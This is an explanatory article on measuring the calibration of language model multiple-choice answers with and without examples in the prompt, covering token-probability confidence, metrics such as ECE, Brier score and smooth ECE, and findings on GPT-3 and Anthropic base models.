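# Calibration of language model answers with and without examples in the prompt

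## Prompts with and without examples, and how a model's confidence is read

Calibration is how closely a predictor's confidence in its answers matches the share of those answers that are right. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Researchers can check large language models in the same way. These models compute probabilities for the next piece of a text, so a researcher can give a model a multiple-choice question and read off a probability for each option. Over thousands of questions, the researcher can then count how often the answers given with 70% confidence were right.

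Calibration varies between models, and for the same model it varies with the prompt (the text the model receives). Some prompts contain only the question, while others first give a few example questions with their correct answers. Studies disagree on whether such examples bring a model's confidence closer to its actual success rate.

### From a question to a prompt

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given a prompt, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, published by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, describes two ways an evaluator can use these probabilities. The first is to generate an answer with software that picks a token, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.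 The second is to run the model once and compare the probabilities of the few tokens that would count as answers.

The second way needs a prompt that breaks off exactly where the answer belongs. By convention it ends with the word "Answer:".

```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about astronomy.

Which planet is closest to the Sun?
A. Venus
B. Mercury
C. Mars
D. Earth
Answer:
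```

This prompt is zero-shot, because it contains an instruction and a question but no solved example. A two-shot prompt for the same question has two:

```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about astronomy.

What force keeps the Moon in orbit around the Earth?
A. Magnetism
B. Friction
C. Air pressure
D. Gravity
Answer: D

Which of these is a star?
A. The Sun
B. The Moon
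C. Jupiter
D. Halley's Comet
Answer: A

Which planet is closest to the Sun?
A. Venus
B. Mercury
C. Mars
D. Earth
Answer:
```

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which presented OpenAI's model GPT-3, defined these terms. It used "few-shot" to mean as many examples as the model's input could hold, typically 10 to 100; later work often uses five. The examples are text placed before the question, and they affect only the response to that prompt. They don't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Fine-tuning does change the weights, usually with thousands of labelled examples.

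Brown and colleagues considered zero-shot the most convenient setting but also the most difficult, since even a person may not be able to tell from an instruction alone what form an answer should take. Their results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, suggest how much form can matter. The passage alone does not indicate that exactly one word should follow, so a model also assigns probability to longer continuations. GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot and 86.4% with a set of examples in a fill-in-the-blank layout, but only 72.5% with a single example. The layout changed along with the number of examples, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the examples. Brown and colleagues also left open whether a model learns a task from its examples or recognises one from training.

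### From scores to a confidence

The model first gives every token a score, called a logit, which can be positive or negative. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that, for the question about the planets, the tokens A, B, C and D receive the scores 2, 4, 1 and 1, and all the other tokens together contribute 22.47 to the sum.

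| Token | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability among all tokens | Probability after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Venus) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| B (Mercury) | 4 | 54.60 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| C (Mars) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| D (Earth) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| All others | – | 22.47 | 0.25 | discarded |

The four letters hold 75% of the probability. Dividing each letter's share by 0.75 makes the four sum to one. The same numbers come out if one ignores the other tokens from the start:

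54.60 / (7.39 + 54.60 + 2.72 + 2.72) = 0.81

B has the largest share, so B is the model's answer, and 0.81 is its confidence.

Small choices in the set-up change measured accuracy and calibration. In many vocabularies, "B" with a space before it and "B" without one are different tokens, and researchers have sometimes read the model's confidence from one and sometimes from the other. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two readings on 15 models. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using the token with the space raised accuracy on a large benchmark from 61.5% to 63.9% and cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 2.6 percentage points to 0.5. Two papers can therefore report different calibration for the same model and questions even if neither contains a mistake.

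The method also requires access to the scores, which companies often withhold. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reports that HELM, one of the main public evaluation projects, stopped using token probabilities because many recent interfaces, including Anthropic's for Claude 3, did not supply them. HELM now has models write out the letter of their answer. Some interfaces return probabilities for only the most likely tokens. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) used the top 20 and rescaled the probabilities over the valid options. As a result, much of the evidence about token-based confidence concerns models with public weights or comes from companies that tested their own models.

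### What the rescaling discards

In the worked example, a quarter of the probability lay outside the four letters. If the other tokens had contributed 607 to the total instead of 22.47, the letters would have held only 10% of the probability, and B about 8%. B's confidence after rescaling would still be 0.81, so the reported figure doesn't show how much probability the four letters held together. Hugging Face illustrates this with a made-up biology question in which the right letter is the most likely of the four, but the most likely token overall is the word "Zygote". The model is marked right if the grader compares only the letters, but wrong if the grader has it write an answer.

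The effect of this loss depends on its size. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, proposed measuring the total probability on the answer options before any rescaling. They were concerned with synonyms that draw probability away from an option, and they showed that the discarded probability cannot change which option wins if it is smaller than the gap between the top two. In the first version of the example, the discarded 0.25 is well below the gap of 0.53 between B and A, so it could not change the answer from B. The confidence in B is less certain, because it should be 0.61 if all of the discarded probability really belonged to Venus and 0.86 if it all belonged to Mercury. In the second version, the discarded probability is 0.90 and the gap is only 0.07, so even the choice of B is open to doubt.

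Synonyms cause the most trouble when the options are words or phrases. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that "computer" and "PC" compete for probability even though they may be the same answer. Having the model answer with an option's letter avoids most of this problem. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from Anthropic, considered it crucial that the model sees the options before it chooses one. They also expected good calibration to be easier to achieve when each option corresponds to a single token.

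Discarding the probability of tokens other than the labels may also inflate confidence. Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026), in *The Silent Vote*, had two small models label online comments by emotion or toxicity. When they counted the probability of tokens close in meaning to a label toward that label, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell sharply, in one case from 0.57 to about 0.07. This is weaker evidence for questions answered with a letter, since a letter has few synonyms. The method also flattens the probabilities, and almost any flattening would narrow the gap for a very overconfident model. The result therefore does not show how much of the overconfidence came from the discarded tokens.

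When two examples in a prompt end in "Answer: D" and "Answer: A", a letter is the obvious way to complete the third answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that showing the options and adding even one example moved probability onto the permitted answers. With two examples, competition from synonyms could have altered at most 5% of instruction-tuned models' predictions on each of three datasets. A few-shot confidence is therefore a share of nearly all the probability, while a zero-shot confidence may be a share of a much smaller part, so the two are not quite the same measurement even though they come from the same formula.

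### Calibration, accuracy and certainty

Kadavath and colleagues call a model's predictions calibrated if the probability it assigns to outcomes matches how often they occur. For example, a model that answers 1,000 questions with about 70% confidence in each is calibrated at that level if about 700 answers are right, overconfident if 550 are right, and underconfident if 850 are right. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) gives the strict definition, which requires this match at every level of confidence.

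Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that assigns 25% to each of four options and is right a quarter of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it does no better than chance. A model that gets 90% of its answers right is still overconfident if it assigns 99% to all of them.

Overconfidence can only be established from a model's answers to many questions, not from a single one. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues report that GPT-3 put the number of chromosomes in human somatic cells at 23, with 97.5% confidence. The correct number is 46 (there are 23 pairs), but even a calibrated model would make about five mistakes in every 200 answers at that confidence. Confidence here always means the value computed from token probabilities. A model can also write "I am 80% sure", and that number may differ from the computed one.

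### Base models and models with further training

A base model is trained only to predict the next token, so it continues whatever text it is given. It may follow a question with an answer or with another question, because its training documents contain both. Kadavath and colleagues worked mainly with base models, which they call pure language models, ranging from 800 million to 52 billion parameters (weights).

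Developers train the models behind chat assistants in further stages. In instruction tuning, they train a base model on instructions paired with suitable responses. In preference training, they use human or automated judgments of which answers are better. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Base models and models trained with RLHF depend on examples to different degrees. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) interprets few-shot prompting as pattern completion, which base models already do, and observes that RLHF particularly strengthens zero-shot ability. Wiegreffe and colleagues found a related difference. Listing the answer options in the prompt led some base models to put more probability on those options but lowered their accuracy. Results about examples and confidence are therefore hard to interpret without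 knowing which kind of model produced them.

### MMLU, and why the comparison matters

Much of the evidence comes from MMLU, a benchmark presented in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues assembled it from freely available practice exams and similar material. It covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and every question has four options. The test set has 14,079 questions, with at least 100 in each subject. A separate set has five fixed examples per subject, so that every model can receive the same ones. The opening line of the astronomy prompts above comes from this benchmark.

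Running MMLU with five examples in the prompt became standard because the examples improved accuracy. The largest GPT-3 model scored about 37.7% zero-shot and 43.9% with five examples. All three widely used implementations that Hugging Face compared use five examples, and Stanford CRFM gives every model the same five per subject.

People who ask a chat assistant a question, however, seldom include five solved examples. Software built on these models often leaves them out too, because each example lengthens the prompt and adds computation. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) tested only zero-shot prompts and notes that any gain from examples requires this extra computation. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) also used zero-shot prompts, asking models whether news articles were real or fake and reading their confidence from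 the letters A and B. It varied which letter stood for "real", because models tend to favour A whatever the question.

For such uses, a calibration figure measured with five examples in the prompt may be the wrong one. An operator who sends every answer below 80% confidence to a human reviewer needs to know how often answers given with 80% confidence are correct when the model is given the prompt the system uses.

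Comparing calibration with and without examples is difficult because examples can change both accuracy and confidence. Suppose a model is right on 38% of questions zero-shot, with an average confidence of 50%. If examples raise its accuracy to 44% without changing its confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 12 points to 6.

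## How calibration is measured

The simplest measure of calibration is the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Several others are in common use, and different measures can lead to different conclusions about whether examples helped. Suppose a hypothetical model answers the same 100 questions with and without examples in the prompt. Without examples, it gives every answer a confidence of 0.40. With examples, it gives half of its answers a confidence of 0.95 and the other half 0.55.

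| Prompt | Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.40 | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Few-shot | 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Few-shot | 0.55 | 50 | 20 | 40% |

The few-shot prompt scores worse than the other prompt on the most widely used measure of calibration, even though most users would prefer it. It yields 60 right answers instead of 40, and its high-confidence answers are right twice as often as its other answers.

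### Comparing confidence with accuracy

Let C be the average confidence over all answers and A the accuracy. The simplest measure is

gap = C − A

The zero-shot gap is 0.40 − 0.40 = 0. The few-shot gap is 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15, and a positive gap means the model is overconfident. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues compared GPT-3's average confidence with its accuracy in this way for each MMLU subject. But opposite errors cancel in this measure. A model that gives 0.9 confidence to half of its answers and 0.5 to the rest, and is right on 70% of each half, has a gap of zero even though neither confidence is accurate.

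Researchers look for such errors by sorting answers into bins, which are ranges of confidence such as 0.5 to 0.6. A reliability diagram has one bar per bin, whose height is the share of correct answers in that bin. If the model is calibrated, the tops of the bars follow the diagonal. In the example, the zero-shot prompt gives a single bar that ends on the diagonal, while the few-shot prompt gives two bars that each end 0.15 below it.

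*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used these diagrams to compare a five-layer image-recognition network designed in 1998 with a 110-layer network designed in 2016. The newer network was more accurate but worse calibrated. Its average confidence was well above its accuracy, whereas the older network's confidence nearly matched its accuracy. Guo and colleagues also point out that the diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a bar for three answers looks as important as a bar for three thousand.

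The expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number. If bin k holds nₖ of the n answers, with accuracy Aₖ and average confidence Cₖ, then

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/n) × |Aₖ − Cₖ|

The zero-shot ECE is |0.40 − 0.40| = 0. The few-shot ECE is 0.5 × |0.80 − 0.95| + 0.5 × |0.40 − 0.55| = 0.15. Because the formula ignores the sign of each difference, an overconfident bin can't offset an underconfident one. ECE is therefore never smaller than the size of the simple gap. The two are equal in the few-shot case because both bins are overconfident.

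The RMS calibration error squares the differences before averaging them and then takes the square root:

RMS calibration error = √( Σₖ (nₖ/n) × (Aₖ − Cₖ)² )

The RMS error for the few-shot prompt is also 0.15, since both bins are off by the same amount. If one bin were perfectly calibrated and the other off by 0.30, ECE would still be 0.15 but the RMS error would be 0.21. Kadavath and colleagues consider the RMS version better motivated in theory but less common in the literature. It is never smaller than ECE on the same bins, so an RMS error from one paper is not directly comparable with an ECE from another. Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest difference in any bin, for uses where the worst case matters most. A bin with very few answers can determine this maximum.

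### The top answer and the other options

All of these figures concern only the option that the model chose. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, separate this "confidence calibration" from a stricter "canonical calibration", which covers the probabilities of all the options. Confidence calibration requires, for every value p,

P(top answer is right, given that its probability is p) = p

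Canonical calibration requires, for every option j and every set of probabilities,

P(option j is right, given the probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄) = pⱼ

In the earlier question about the planets, the model gave A a probability of 0.11, B 0.81, and C and D 0.04 each. Confidence calibration requires only that top answers with a probability of 0.81 be right 81% of the time. Canonical calibration requires that, across all questions with these same four probabilities, A be right in 11%, B in 81%, and C and D in 4% each.

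Few questions share the same four probabilities, so the stricter condition is hard to test. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024) note in *Smooth ECE* that researchers have not agreed on how to measure calibration for more than two options. One compromise is to treat the probability of each option as a separate yes-or-no prediction. Kadavath and colleagues did this for their calibration charts but computed ECE from the top answers alone, to match other work.

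That choice can change the result by a factor of two. Suppose the few-shot model divides its remaining probability equally among the other three options, and those three are right equally often. In the confident half, each of them gets about 0.017 and is right 6.7% of the time. In the other half, each gets 0.15 and is right 20% of the time. These probabilities are all 0.05 too low, while those of the top answers are 0.15 too high. The average gap over all 400 probabilities is therefore 0.075, half the ECE for the top answers alone.

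### Whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

The zero-shot model has an ECE of 0 because its one confidence value equals its accuracy. That value gives a user no way to pick out the doubtful answers, and it is no sign that the model can tell which of its answers are wrong. Discrimination is the extent to which right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). To compute it, one pairs every right answer with every wrong answer and counts the pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence:

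AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer is higher + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

Under the zero-shot prompt, there are 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. All are ties, so AUROC is 0.5, the value for chance. Under the few-shot prompt, there are 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 40 × 30 = 1,200 of them, and 40 × 10 + 20 × 30 = 1,000 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (1,200 + 500) / 2,400 = 0.71.

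AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If the few-shot model gave 0.60 and 0.59 instead of 0.95 and 0.55, its AUROC would still be 0.71. AUROC therefore complements ECE but can't replace it.

*Calibrate to Discriminate* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares two simulated models that ECE does not distinguish, although they have the same accuracy and only one is more accurate when it is more confident. The other is equally accurate at every level of confidence. The paper reports a pattern close to this second one in Llama chat models, which were about as accurate at low confidence as at high confidence on five text-classification tasks, both with no examples in the prompt and with ten.

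To detect this, Cheng and colleagues use the macro-average calibration error, which is the average distance between confidence and outcome, computed separately for right and wrong answers and then averaged over the two groups. In the example, the zero-shot model's confidence averages 0.60 below 1 on right answers and 0.40 above 0 on wrong ones, so its error is 0.50, compared with 0.42 for the few-shot model. Despite its name, the metric is closer to a measure of discrimination, because any model with a constant confidence gets 0.50, whether that confidence is calibrated or far too high.

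### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, reflects both calibration and discrimination. If cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, then

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. Under the zero-shot prompt, each right answer adds 0.60² = 0.36 and each wrong one 0.40² = 0.16, so the score is 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24. Under the few-shot prompt the sum has four parts:

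(40 × 0.05² + 10 × 0.95² + 20 × 0.45² + 30 × 0.55²) / 100 = 0.2225

The few-shot prompt thus has the better Brier score despite its worse ECE. A little algebra explains why. Take a group of answers that all have confidence c and of which a share A is right. The average squared error in the group is

A(1 − c)² + (1 − A)c² = (c − A)² + A(1 − A)

The term (c − A)² is zero only if the confidence c equals the accuracy A. A forecaster who wants the lowest expected score should therefore give her true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The term A(1 − A) remains even with the best possible c, because a single number can't match outcomes that differ within the group.

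Averaging over several groups gives the division that meteorologists use:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is Σₖ (nₖ/n) × (Cₖ − Aₖ)², the square of the RMS calibration error. Despite the name, a low value is good.
- Resolution is Σₖ (nₖ/n) × (Aₖ − A)², which grows as the accuracy of the groups moves away from the overall accuracy.
- Uncertainty is A(1 − A), which depends only on the overall accuracy.

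The division is exact if all answers in a group have the same confidence, as they do here. Ordinary bins leave a small remainder.

| Part | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0 | 0.0225 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.04 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.2225 |

The examples made the model overconfident, which worsened the score by 0.0225, but they also helped it better separate right answers from wrong ones, which improved the score by 0.04. ECE reflects only the overconfidence.

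Overconfidence is also the easier of the two problems to correct. Replacing the confidences of 0.95 and 0.55 with the true success rates of 0.80 and 0.40 would lower the few-shot Brier score to 0.20. For the zero-shot prompt, no replacement value can lower the score below 0.24, because all the answers have the same confidence.

The same correction can change ECE and the Brier score by very different amounts. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) trained a small separate model to adjust the confidence of language models in few-shot classification. Across three language models, it cut the average ECE from 18.1% to 5.4%, but the Brier score only from 0.432 to 0.381. (These Brier scores presumably cover all the options, since 0.381 would be implausibly high for nearly calibrated top answers.) Most of the original Brier score therefore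 came from something other than the miscalibration their method removed.

### How the choice of bins changes ECE

The invented model has at most two confidence values per prompt, so the choice of bins hardly matters. Real models give thousands of different values, so the analyst has to choose the bin boundaries.

Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.72 to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 0.78 to another 50, of which 30 are right. It is underconfident in the first group and overconfident in the second, by 0.18 each time. With a single bin from 0.7 to 0.8, the average confidence is 0.75 and the accuracy is 75%, so ECE is 0. If the analyst divides the bin at 0.75, ECE is 0.18. *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* says that the choice of bins is fairly arbitrary and lets an analyst "fudge results", intentionally or not.

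Narrower bins reduce this cancellation, but each holds fewer answers, so chance affects the result more. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions with confidences close to 0.70, and the analyst sorts the answers into ten bins of ten. Each bin would average seven right answers, but some will have five and others nine. Deviations in either direction add to ECE. The average deviation is about 1.1 answers in ten, so the expected ECE is about 0.11 even though the model is perfectly calibrated. With 1,000 questions it would be about 0.04, and with the 14,079 questions of MMLU about 0.01. A single MMLU subject can have as few as 100 questions, so a moderate ECE there may be mostly chance.

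Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, studied the bias of binned ECE using simulations in which they knew the true error. Binned ECE could be too low or too high, depending on the kind of miscalibration, the number of questions and the number of bins. The bias was strongest for perfectly calibrated models. This can distort a comparison of two prompts, because the ECE of the better-calibrated prompt may be overestimated more.

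The bias also depends on how widely the confidences vary. A calibrated model that assigns a confidence of 0.40 to all 100 answers fills only one fixed-width bin, and its expected ECE is about 0.04 instead of 0.11. If examples in the prompt make a model spread its confidences over more bins, its measured ECE can rise even if its calibration has not changed.

With bins of equal width, a confident model may have most of its answers between 0.9 and 1.0 and only a handful in the other bins. Equal-count bins, which each hold the same number of answers, divide the crowded range more finely and leave no bin nearly empty. Kadavath and colleagues use ten equal-count bins. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-count bins gave less biased estimates of calibration error than equal-width bins.

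With equal-count bins, the analyst still has to choose the number of bins, and opposite errors can still cancel within a bin. Equal-count bins also handle ties badly. The zero-shot model in the main example gives 0.40 to all its answers, so dividing them into ten bins of ten would be arbitrary. By chance, some bins would have two right answers and others six, and ECE would be around 0.12 instead of 0.

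Other methods adjust the estimate itself. Roelofs and colleagues proposed one that uses as many equal-count bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. They also found a "debiased" estimator reliable. Its squared form estimates the part of each bin's squared difference that is due to chance, Aₖ(1 − Aₖ)/(nₖ − 1), and subtracts it. For the few-shot prompt, this lowers the RMS error from 0.15 to about 0.14. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved that the number of samples needed grows with the square root of the number of bins for an estimator from meteorology, but with the number of bins itself for the usual estimator. Going from 10 bins to 1,000 would then require about 10 times as many questions instead of 100 times.

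### Smooth ECE

ECE can jump when a model's confidence barely changes, even with unlimited data. Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues (2024) analyze this discontinuity mathematically in *How Flawed Is ECE?*. For example, suppose the zero-shot model's confidence rose from 0.40 to 0.401 on the 40 right answers and fell to 0.399 on the 60 wrong ones. A bin boundary at 0.40 would then separate the right answers from the wrong ones, and ECE would rise from 0 to 0.48.

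Błasiok and Nakkiran avoid such jumps by replacing bins with a gradual weighting. For each answer they take the outcome minus the confidence, yᵢ − cᵢ, and spread this difference over nearby confidence levels with a bell-shaped curve K of width σ. They reflect the curve at 0 and 1 so that none of it falls outside the possible range. They then add up the curves at every level t, ignore the sign of the total, and sum over all levels:

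smooth ECE at width σ = ∫ |(1/n) Σᵢ K(t, cᵢ) × (yᵢ − cᵢ)| dt

A larger σ lets more of the opposite errors cancel, so the result falls or stays the same as σ grows. Błasiok and Nakkiran use the only value of σ at which the result equals σ, so the analyst has no setting to adjust. In one of their demonstrations, ECE with 15 bins was 0.161 and smooth ECE was 0.138 ± 0.016. The margin comes from bootstrapping, which recomputes the measure on many random resamples of the data.

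In the main example, smooth ECE gives the same values as ordinary ECE, 0 and 0.15. After the change from 0.40 to 0.401 and 0.399, smooth ECE would be about 0.02 instead of 0.48. For the model with confidences of 0.72 and 0.78, it would be about 0.06, which is between the values from one bin (0) and two bins (0.18).

Whether 0.06 is the right value in that last case depends on how the confidences are used. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that smooth ECE gives upper and lower bounds on the smallest change in confidence that would make a model calibrated. Here that change is small, because moving every confidence to 0.75, a shift of 0.03, would be enough. But an operator who accepts only answers with confidence above 0.75 would accept the group that is right 60% of the time and reject the group that is right 90% of the time, so 0.06 would understate her problem.

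The method also applies only to yes-or-no outcomes, so an analyst must first reduce multiple-choice results to that form, for example by recording only whether each top answer was right. When a forecaster uses only a few distinct values, such as multiples of 10%, Błasiok and Nakkiran themselves consider bins aligned with those values very reasonable. A small test set still causes chance errors. For the model that gives 0.40 to everything, smooth ECE equals the size of the simple gap, which chance alone would make about 0.04 on 100 questions.

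Smooth ECE also does not measure discrimination. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) criticises its diagrams for omitting sharpness, a quantity related to resolution, and finds that the omission made two correction methods much harder to compare. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists a different measure under the same name, with a fixed smoothing width of 0.01, so readers may need to check which one a paper uses.

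### Comparing prompts that differ in accuracy

The comparison between the two prompts in the main example comes out the same with equal-count bins or smoothing. A model with one well-chosen confidence value still has almost no calibration error, and a more accurate and more discriminating model may still have a larger one. A study of zero-shot and few-shot prompts should therefore report accuracy and average confidence for each prompt, so that readers can see whether a smaller gap came from a change in confidence or only from more right answers. ECE or smooth ECE then adds the errors that cancel out in the average, provided the study describes its bins or smoothing and gives a margin of error. Since both prompts use the same questions, the margin should be for the difference between them, estimated by resampling the questions and recomputing both results each time.

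AUROC is also worth reporting, but the values with and without examples are not perfectly comparable. Examples in the prompt change which questions the model answers correctly, so the two values are computed from different sets of right and wrong answers.

Dhar and colleagues sensibly report the Brier score, a combined measure, alongside smooth ECE. However, the version for top answers needs careful interpretation because it can be better for the less accurate of two prompts. A model that gives 0.30 to every answer and is right 30% of the time has a Brier score of 0.21. That is better than the 0.24 of the zero-shot prompt and even the 0.2225 of the few-shot prompt, which has twice the accuracy. This happens because the uncertainty term, A(1 − A), is highest at 50% accuracy and falls on either side. The term is equal for the two prompts in the main example only because their accuracies, 40%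 and 60%, are equally far from 50%.

A version over all options avoids this. If pᵢⱼ is the probability of option j on question i, and yᵢⱼ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, then

Brier score over all options = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − yᵢⱼ)²

This version scores both prompts against the same answer key, whereas the version for top answers scores whether each prompt's own choice was right. If the models divide their remaining probability equally among the other three options, the 30% model scores 0.747, the zero-shot prompt 0.72 and the few-shot prompt 0.56. A model that gives 0.25 to every option would score 0.75, so the zero-shot prompt is only slightly better than a uniform guess.

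The negative log-likelihood, another standard measure that Guo and colleagues describe, also uses the probability p that the model assigns to the right option. It is the average of −ln(p) over the questions, and it falls from 1.33 to 1.12 between the two prompts. Because −ln(p) has no upper limit, a few wrong answers given with near certainty can dominate the average.

How much each measure matters depends on how the confidence is used. If software uses the numbers as they are, ECE and the sign of the gap matter most. If the operator can use labelled questions to correct the numbers, discrimination matters more, because a correction can remove overconfidence but can't separate answers that have the same confidence. For a fixed cutoff, the most direct measures are the number of answers above it and the share of those that are right. With a cutoff of 0.80, all 100 zero-shot answers go to a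 human reviewer. Of the few-shot answers, 50 go to the reviewer and 50 skip review, and 10 of those that skip it are wrong.

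## Base models with no examples and with five

Two early studies of base models both found that examples in the prompt improve calibration, but their results differed on how well calibrated the models were without examples. In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 was poorly calibrated on MMLU without examples and only somewhat better calibrated with five. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that Anthropic's base models were typically well calibrated without examples and better still with five. Newer models have replaced these, but the possible reasons for the difference also apply to later comparisons.

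### GPT-3 on MMLU

Hendrycks and colleagues compared GPT-3's average confidence with its accuracy in each of the 57 subjects, once without examples and once with the subject's five fixed examples.

| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all subjects | 37.7% | 43.9% |
| Largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any subject | 24 points | 14 points |
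| Correlation between confidence and accuracy across subjects | 0.63 | 0.81 |

The three smaller GPT-3 models scored about 25% with either prompt, which is what guessing would give.

The correlation shows whether confidence was higher in the subjects where GPT-3 did better. It doesn't show calibration, since a model whose confidence was 20 points too high in every subject would have a correlation of 1. The rise from 0.63 to 0.81 may also be partly due to accuracy alone. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated in every subject, and chance moves each measured accuracy by about 4 points. If the true accuracies vary between subjects with a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected correlation is 10/√(10² + 4²) = 0.93. If they vary by only 6 points, it is 0.83. With examples, GPT-3's accuracy ranged from 26% in college chemistry to 69% in US foreign policy. When a model is closer to guessing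 in most subjects, its accuracy varies less between them, which lowers the expected correlation.

Hendrycks and colleagues also report an RMS calibration error of 19.4% in elementary mathematics without examples. Some of this error is due to chance, because with ten bins and an accuracy of about 30%, even a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured RMS error of about 14 points on 100 questions and about 7 on 400. The squares of the chance error and the real error add up to roughly the square of the measured error, so the real error was probably between 13 and 18 points, which is still large.

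Even with examples in its prompt, GPT-3 made confident mistakes on individual questions. It put the number of human chromosomes at 23 with 97.5% confidence. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that many of its most confident mistakes were, like this one, right answers to slightly different questions.

### How much of the largest gap is chance

An MMLU subject can have as few as 100 test questions. With 100 questions and 40% accuracy, the standard error of measured accuracy is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100) = 0.049, or about 5 points. Even if GPT-3's average confidence had matched its true accuracy in every subject, the measured gaps between the two would have varied around zero by about 5 points. The largest of 57 such gaps would typically be about 2.5 standard errors, or 12 points.

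The 24-point gap is nearly five standard errors. The probability that chance alone would produce a gap that large in at least one of 57 subjects is below one in 10,000, so without examples GPT-3 was clearly miscalibrated in at least one subject. For the 14-point gap, the probability is about one in five. That is an overestimate, because the average subject has nearly 250 questions and a standard error of about 3 points. Still, much of the 14 points may be due to chance. The largest of 57 gaps is likely to be one that chance widened, so the true gap in that subject was probably smaller.

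The fall from 24 to 14 points is also weak evidence about the typical subject, because each number comes from only one subject. It doesn't establish that the examples changed GPT-3's confidence either, because they raised its accuracy by 6.2 points on average, and that alone would narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy wherever the model was overconfident.

### Anthropic's models and lettered options

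Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had reason to expect poor results, because earlier work on question answering, including Jiang and colleagues (2021), had typically found that a model's predictions needed adjusting before they were well calibrated. But Rae and colleagues (2021) had briefly studied the calibration of DeepMind's model Gopher on MMLU, with promising results, and this led the Anthropic researchers to try several ways of laying out a question.

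They tested four base models, the largest with 52 billion parameters. Their main benchmark was BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, from which they took every multiple-choice task. By default, BIG-bench lists the options without letters:

```
Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
choice: Venus
choice: Mercury
choice: Mars
Answer:
```

In the default layout, a model must write out its answer, such as "Mercury". In the layout that worked best, the options carry the labels (A), (B) and (C), and the model answers with a label. Kadavath and colleagues considered it crucial for the model to see the options, but they found worse calibration with the default layout even though it shows the same options. Replacing an option with "none of the above" also made calibration worse.

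Kadavath and colleagues found that their models were typically well calibrated on BIG-bench without examples when the answer options were lettered, and that five examples improved calibration further. They published this comparison as a chart without exact figures, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size. Larger models were better calibrated in almost all cases. Across the BIG-bench tasks, however, the researchers saw no noticeable relation between a model's accuracy on a task and its calibration error on that task.

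### How rival wordings split an answer's probability

Letters are needed because different wordings of the same answer compete for probability, as Holtzman and colleagues described. Suppose a question asks which gas plants take in for photosynthesis, and the model does not see the options. Counting every wording of each answer, the model gives 80% to carbon dioxide, 12% to oxygen and 8% to nitrogen. But it would usually write "CO2", so the exact words "carbon dioxide" receive only 20%. An evaluator who looks up the probabilities of the listed wordings and rescales them to sum to 100% gets a confidence very different from 80%.

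| Answer | Probability over all wordings | Probability of the listed wording | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| carbon dioxide | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| oxygen | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| nitrogen | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

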